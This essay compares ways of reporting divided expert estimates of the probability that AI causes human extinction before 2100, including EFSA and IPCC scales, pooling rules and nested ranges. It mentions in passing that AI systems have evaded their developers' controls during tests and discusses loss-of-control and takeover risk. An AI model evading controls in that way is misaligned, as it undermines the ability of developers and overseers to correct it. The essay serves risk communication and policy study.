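Suppose a government asks a panel how probable it is that AI will cause human extinction this century, and the panel splits into two equal camps. The sceptics' median answer is 0.1%, and the concerned camp's is 20%. These illustrative figures are close to the 0.12% and 20% that the Forecasting Research Institute's two groups gave in 2023 for a somewhat broader outcome.

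### A question both camps can answer

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) analyses the routes by which AI might cause a global disaster. It requires assessors who give a probability of such a disaster to specify the event, the setting in which people use the AI, the period, and the evidence and assumptions behind the figure. It also requires them to distinguish a catastrophe from a loss of control over the future, because people could lose control through gradual changes in institutions without any catastrophe.

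So the panel should leave out "disempowerment", which the AI Impacts survey included. A question that would pass EFSA's test is "Will the world's population fall below 5,000 before 1 January 2100, with AI as the main cause?" The panel would still have to decide whether AI counts as the "main cause" of a pandemic that people started with its help.

The term used for a risk can depend on the period the probability covers. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that a harm can be improbable in any one interaction with an AI system and still be probable over a year. Similarly, a harm can be improbable in any one year and still be probable over a century. If the risk is the same every year, a 20% probability by the end of 2099 is about 0.3% a year. On EFSA's scale, 20% is "unlikely" and 0.3% is "almost impossible", although both figures express the same belief.

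### EFSA's format

On the same scale, the sceptics' 0.1% is also "almost impossible" (0–1%). A panel that used EFSA's table to cover both camps would have to combine every category from "almost impossible" to "unlikely":

> The probability that AI will cause human extinction before 2100 is 0–33%.

Both ends of this range come from the table, and neither is close to the typical view in either camp. EFSA prefers experts to state their own range, which here might be 0.1–20%. But 0.1% and 20% are the two camps' medians, so up to half the sceptics could be below the range and up to half the concerned camp above it.

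The range 0–33% is also the IPCC's definition of "unlikely". Both camps could therefore agree that extinction is "unlikely", even though one thinks it 200 times as probable as the other does.

An official who reads 0–33% must still decide which probability to act on. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* describes how a regulator can use the upper end of a range to err on the side of caution, or the lower end to avoid unnecessary rules. For this range, that means acting as if the probability were 33% or as if it were zero.

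The panel could pool its answers into one figure instead. The plain average is

(0.1% + 20%) / 2 = 10.05%

Another common rule takes the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. For the sceptics they are 0.001/0.999, or about 0.001, and for the concerned camp 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The geometric mean is the square root of the two multiplied together:

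√(0.001 × 0.25) ≈ 0.0158

Converting the odds back to a probability gives 0.0158/1.0158, or about 1.6%. On EFSA's scale, 1.6% is "extremely unlikely", whereas the plain average is "unlikely".

The plain average suits someone who thinks one camp has judged the evidence correctly but has no idea which. It barely changes with how sceptical the sceptics are. If their median were 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the average would still be 10.0%, while the geometric mean of the odds would fall to about 0.16%. The geometric mean has the opposite fault of being too sensitive to very low answers, since a single answer of zero makes the whole panel's figure zero.

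The geometric rule does handle new evidence better, because its result doesn't depend on whether the panel pools before or after taking the evidence into account. If both camps agree that a new finding doubles the odds of extinction, the geometric rule gives 3.1% in either order. The plain average gives 18.3% if the panel pools first and 16.8% if it pools afterwards.

Both results also depend on whom the government invited:

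| Make-up of the panel | Plain average | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Three concerned members for each sceptic | 15.0% (unlikely) | 5.9% (very unlikely) |
| Equal numbers | 10.05% (unlikely) | 1.6% (extremely unlikely) |
| Three sceptics for each concerned member | 5.1% (very unlikely) | 0.4% (almost impossible) |

The pooled figure ranges over four of EFSA's nine terms across these rows, although nobody on the panel changed their mind. Taking the median of the whole panel wouldn't help much. With two equal camps whose estimates don't overlap, the median would be halfway between the estimates of the most worried sceptic and the least worried member of the other camp, so it would depend on only those two people.

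EFSA's rules don't require a panel to do any of this. EFSA says seeking consensus should not mean compromise, and it allows minority opinions. A figure of 10% would be the kind of compromise it warns against, because the sceptics think that figure is about 100 times too high and the concerned camp thinks it is half what it should be.

There is still a good case for one figure. The government can adopt only one policy, so somebody has to weigh the camps against each other, and a published rule lets outsiders check how the panel did it. The choice of rule may not matter. With equal camps, both pooled figures are above 1%, so a government that would adopt a safety measure at 1% can do so without choosing between the rules. The case for the range is that the panel claims no more than it can support.

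### The IPCC's format

Under the 2010 note by Mastrandrea and colleagues, a team with limited evidence and low agreement reports those two ratings and nothing else:

> AI could cause human extinction before 2100 (limited evidence, low agreement).

If a team rated the evidence "medium" because developers have seen AI systems break out of tests, it might write "low confidence" or "very low confidence". The rules discourage adding a likelihood to either. The reader learns that experts are unsure, but not whether the risk is nearer 0.1% or 20%.

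The word "could" is another problem with the sentence. Both camps give extinction a probability above zero, so they agree that AI could cause it. The team might also have written "AI will not cause human extinction before 2100". The sceptics think that 99.9% probable and the concerned camp 80%. Both would call it "likely" on the IPCC's scale, so agreement would be high. The same opinions can therefore be rated as "low" or "high" agreement, depending on which statement the team chooses.

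Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to consider stating a finding both ways round, because people take a 10% chance of dying more seriously than a 90% chance of surviving. They also warn against findings so general that they lose their meaning, which would rule out writing that AI "could" cause a catastrophe.

The format works best when authors divide the subject into several findings. The note asks them to rate causes and effects separately, and lets them state a finding as plain fact where the evidence is overwhelming. A better IPCC-style version would be:

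> AI systems have evaded their developers' controls during tests. Developers have no reliable method of controlling systems much more capable than today's (medium confidence). Experts disagree about the probability that such systems will cause human extinction before 2100 (limited evidence, low agreement).

An official can now see that the solid evidence is about present systems and that support weakens with each step towards extinction. A single probability of extinction, whether 1.6% or 10%, would not show this. Leaving out the number also prevents newspapers from quoting it without the caveats. Where a process is poorly known, the note requires authors to explain which factors govern it and which indicators to watch, so the government would know what to monitor.

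The chapter could also contain the camps' figures. Under the note, teams should decide early where they need to describe a range of views and where they need a collective one. The note lists a formal survey of experts as a source of probability distributions, which teams should plot. But teams are expected to have high confidence in those distributions, which a panel split between 0.1% and 20% could hardly claim.

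### Nested ranges

In the version proposed by Helgeson and colleagues, authors attach confidence to a probability range, and a wider range can earn more of it. Suppose nearly everyone in both camps gives a probability below 50%. The panel might write:

> The probability that AI will cause human extinction before 2100 is 0.1–20% (medium confidence) and 0–50% (high confidence).

Helgeson and colleagues say their method works when outcomes are divided into two groups, so it can be applied to a yes/no question about extinction without technical difficulty. Each set of probability curves then becomes a set of single probabilities.

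The inner range is difficult to choose. Authors would normally start from the figures that seem most plausible and widen the range from there. But a range around the pooled figures, such as 1–10%, would contain neither camp's median, and 0–1% would reflect only the sceptics' view. The inner range has to include both medians, so it is nearly as wide as EFSA's. Even "medium confidence" may be too high, because the estimates of up to half the panel could lie outside the range.

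The outer range is the more useful addition. It shows that nearly all the experts think extinction is less probable than not. It also shows how much further an extremely cautious government might go. Brian Hill's rule uses the range with the highest confidence when the stakes are highest, so a government that considered only the worst case would treat extinction as a 50% risk. That would justify almost any measure that reduced the risk, unless the measure had grave dangers of its own, which the government would have to judge just as cautiously.

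### Each camp's probability with its reasons

The panel could also decline to combine its answers:

Half the panel are sceptics, with a median probability of 0.1%. They expect AI to advance slowly enough for people to find and correct dangerous faults, and they think it would be extremely hard to kill almost everyone. The other half have a median of 20%. They expect systems more capable than people within a few decades, and doubt that developers will control them or that governments will stop a race to build them.

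These reasons are invented, but they match the sources of disagreement in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI. The sources it lists are when advanced AI will arrive, how hard it is to make AI pursue the goals people intend, how well governments can respond and how AI might fail. It adds that there is no standard method for turning these factors into a probability of doom. A panel could ask both camps about each factor and report where their answers differ.

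*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that the probability of an existential outcome by way of a catastrophe is the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the probability of that outcome if the catastrophe happens. Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament can be broken down this way. Dividing each group's median probability of extinction by 2100 by its median for a catastrophe suggests that the AI experts saw about a 25% chance (3% / 12%) that a catastrophe would end in extinction, and the superforecasters about 18% (0.38% / 2.13%). The two groups therefore seem to have disagreed mainly about how likely a catastrophe is, and much less about how likely it would be to end in extinction. This is only a rough guide, because a ratio of two medians need not match any forecaster's opinion.

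The best argument for printing both figures is that officials can apply weights of their own. If an official thinks there is a probability *w* that the concerned camp is right, and otherwise trusts the sceptics, her overall probability of extinction is

0.1% + *w* × 19.9%

If she would act at a 1% probability of catastrophe, she should act as long as *w*, the chance she gives the concerned camp of being right, is above about 4.5%. She can therefore find that camp unconvincing and still have reason to act. If she would act only at 5%, *w* has to be at least about 25%. She couldn't work this out from "0–33%" or "low agreement", and using a pooled 10% would mean accepting the panel's weights.

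This version can also distort opinion. The Institute found two distinct camps in 2023 partly because it had set out to find them, whereas the answers to the latest AI Impacts survey look more spread out than divided into two groups. When many people have answered, a chart of all their answers would be more accurate than two medians.

Printing two figures side by side also suggests that the camps deserve equal weight. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry more, but people who are already worried are also more likely to study the subject. The panel could report how much each camp has worked on the question without claiming that this settles who is right.

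### Weak evidence and divided opinion

The table compares the four versions.

| | EFSA's format | IPCC's format | Nested ranges | Each camp with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it show disagreement? | Not in the range or pooled figure itself | Yes, but not how large it is | Not in the ranges themselves | Yes, with its size |
| Does it separate weak evidence from divided opinion? | No | Only if authors print both ratings | No | Yes, if each camp describes its evidence |
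| Can it distinguish 0.01% from 0.9%? | In numbers, but not in its terms | Not without a number | In numbers | In numbers |
| Likeliest misreading | A guess looks precise | Low confidence means low risk | High confidence means high risk | The camps deserve equal weight |
| Can people update it by calculation? | Yes | No | Yes, range by range | Yes, camp by camp |
| Can people score it? | A single figure, but hardly a wide range | No | Hardly | Yes, on shorter-term questions |

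Two imaginary panels show why weak evidence should be distinguished from divided opinion. On the first, every member is unable to narrow the probability of AI catastrophe beyond 0.1–20%. On the second, half the members are confident it is 0.1% and half are confident it is 20%. EFSA's method gives the same range for both. The IPCC's method might rate the first panel "limited evidence, high agreement" and the second "medium evidence, low agreement", but the summary could still give "low confidence" for both. A government might pay the first panel for research, but it would do better to ask the second why its members interpret the same research so differently.

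Researchers could ask each panel member for a range as well as a probability. Wide ranges would show that individuals are unsure, and narrow ranges far apart would show that they disagree. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* describes doing this with AI models, each of which gave a probability, a 90% interval for it, a short explanation and the most likely of four causes (loss of control, competitive pressure, failures within organisations and malicious use). The same questions would also be good to ask people. The researchers would have to explain what a 90% interval for the probability of a one-off event means. They could, for example, define it as the range in which the person expects her probability to lie after a year of further study.

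### Probabilities below 1%

Both scales put everything from 0% to 1% in their lowest category. This works for most questions about food, since few officials would treat a 0.01% chance that intake exceeds a limit differently from a 0.9% chance. But with a world population of about 8 billion, a 0.01% probability of extinction amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, and a 0.9% probability amounts to 72 million. Halving the risk would save 90 times as many lives on average in the second case.

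This affects the sceptics' estimates most. A reader who sees "almost impossible (0–1%)" can't tell whether their median is 0.1% or 1%, and an official who would act at 0.5% needs to know. EFSA's experts can avoid the problem by writing "0.1%" or "0.05–0.2%". IPCC authors may also give a narrower range, but only when they have enough information to support it, and they don't have enough about AI catastrophe.

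*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) offers a scale whose levels are a factor of ten apart, such as 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. A probability of 0.9% therefore falls in a higher level than one just below or just above 0.01%. However, the top level runs from 10% to 100%, so the concerned camp's 20% falls in the same level as a 90% probability of catastrophe. EFSA's terms separate probabilities above 10% much better, and a scale for AI risk would need those terms as well as this scale's finer lower levels.

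The reference examples beside the levels also show how hard it is to judge small probabilities. The level from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 includes rolling a double six three times in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 46,656. Four of a kind in poker (about 1 in 4,165) appears one level below a straight flush, although a straight flush is much rarer. If people who design a scale can misplace events with known probabilities, experts may easily be wrong by a factor of ten about an event with no precedent. A finer scale lets the sceptics state their estimates more precisely, but it doesn't make an estimate of 0.1% better founded than one of 0.5%.

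### How readers might misread or misuse each version

"AI will cause human extinction before 2100 (low confidence)" sounds like it means extinction is improbable. Under the IPCC's definition, it means only that the claim has a weak basis, and a team could have equally low confidence in a claim that the risk is small. The reader experiments on climate and security didn't test for this mistake, but it seems easy to make, especially since people use "confidence" to mean probability in everyday speech.

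Officials may also take "low confidence" as a sign of poor work. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), which applies Terje Aven's strength-of-knowledge ratings to AI, stresses that a low rating doesn't mean the assessment is poor. The rating is meant to help people decide, for example, whether to collect more data before acting.

That use creates its own danger, because a government or company that wants to delay can say it is waiting for better evidence. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which officials may get the evidence they need too late to act on it. A confidence rating does not show when waiting becomes dangerous, so the panel could add a sentence on how soon new evidence is likely to arrive and what might happen in the meantime.

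Confidence ratings may also tend towards caution. Herrando-Pérez et al. (2019) attribute the conservative tone they found in the IPCC's 2013 volume on physical science partly to the IPCC's guidance and partly to politically motivated debates about climate. Reports on AI would face similar pressure from companies as well as governments.

Numbers have the opposite weakness: people can quote them to cause alarm or to dismiss it. A campaigner can quote "0–33%" as "up to a one in three chance of extinction", although 33% is only the boundary of a category, and an opponent can quote the same range as "possibly zero". The pooled figures are even easier to exploit because either side can choose the pooling rule that suits it. "10.05%" also looks like a measurement, a problem that rounding to 10% only slightly reduces.

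The word "unlikely" can also be misread. Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that readers interpret a likelihood term differently depending on how serious the consequences seem. People may therefore read "unlikely" as one probability for a wet summer and a quite different one for extinction. Printing the number beside the term should limit this.

A statement of both camps' views is a little harder to quote selectively, because anyone who quotes only the 20% visibly leaves out half the sentence, though newspapers will still do so.

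### Updating and scoring

If a finding led everyone to double their odds of extinction, EFSA's 0–33% would become about 0–50%, and each camp could update its own figure the same way. No calculation can update "low confidence". One new finding may leave the evidence "limited", so the IPCC-style sentence could stay the same even though everyone on the panel had become more worried. A team might even rate agreement lower, because such a finding widens the gap between the camps in percentage points.

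Scoring these judgements is harder. If AI causes extinction, nobody will be alive to score them, and if it doesn't, survival will be only weak evidence for the sceptics' view. The sceptics gave survival a probability of 99.9% and the concerned camp gave it 80%, so survival is only about 1.25 times as probable on the sceptics' view. Someone who initially thought each camp equally likely to be right would, if humanity survived to 2100, give the sceptics about a 56% chance of being right.

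This affects every format, and the only remedy is to score something else. Camps that give reasons can turn them into predictions about the next few years, such as whether developers will lose control of an AI system outside a test or whether a promising safety method will work on more capable models. Each camp can then give each prediction a probability. A good score would show which camp understands the steps that lead to extinction, though it wouldn't prove that camp right about extinction itself. Authors who follow the IPCC's advice to list key indicators could do the same by giving each indicator a probability.

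### Proposals to use these formats for AI risk

The LessWrong forum post *AIS terminology proposal* recommends that AI safety researchers adopt the IPCC's likelihood terms, especially when they address the public. Its author suspects that most people who dispute the risk are honestly confused, and thinks defined terms would help them. The author favours the IPCC's terms because another field already knows them and has tested them over some thirty years of controversy. The author also likes their overlapping ranges, because a researcher is more likely to want to say "at least 66%" than "56–70%".

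The author thinks the strongest objection is that AI researchers sometimes need figures more extreme than 1% or 99%, and replies that they should give numbers in those cases. The post recommends always putting a number after the term, as in "likely (75%)", and says that a number alone is usually best. That is closer to EFSA's practice than to the IPCC's, and the post doesn't propose adopting the confidence scale. Nobody seems to have proposed using EFSA's own scale for AI catastrophe. One commenter pointed out that British government departments already use another set of terms, whose ranges don't overlap.

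The proposal would change little for the two camps. Both could call extinction "unlikely", so only the number in brackets would distinguish their judgements.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends a diagram for reporting confidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a particular AI system is safe enough to release. The diagram would show at least the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and a numerical confidence level. This resembles the IPCC's grid with a probability added. A reader could see, for instance, that reviewers agree with the argument but that the probability is still low.

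A panel on catastrophe would need to change two details of this example before using it. First, the sample claim is that a system does not pose "unacceptable cyber-risk", and EFSA would object that scientists shouldn't decide what is acceptable. Second, "scientific agreement" here means that outsiders such as regulators have taken part in the safety case and reviewed it thoroughly, which is much narrower than agreement among all the experts on a subject.

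Others want AI to have a process like the IPCC's, whatever scale it uses for uncertainty. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) argues that AI researchers could reach a similar consensus despite their deep divisions, and that NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, should organise it. It says the field has too few reputable ways of drawing evidence together for policymakers. This may well be true, but climate scientists agree on far more of the basic processes than AI researchers do, and a consensus text on extinction might contain little beyond a statement that experts disagree.

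The United Nations panel is the nearest thing to such a body. The General Assembly established it in 2025 to document scientific consensus and disagreement about AI. The executive summary of its first report, from July 2026, warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It gives no probability or confidence rating for that warning. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point, so a reader can't tell whether any panel member objected to the sentence or thought it too weak.

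The United Nations expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027, which leaves time to choose a format. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a submission written before the panel existed on how it should work, proposed that each working group publish an update six months after its report, which would suit a subject on which the evidence changes so fast. It also proposed adding dissenting opinions to the reports as footnotes. Footnotes would preserve the reasons of a small minority, but they would not suit an evenly split panel, because one camp's estimate of 0.1% or 20% would be in the main text and the other's in a footnote.
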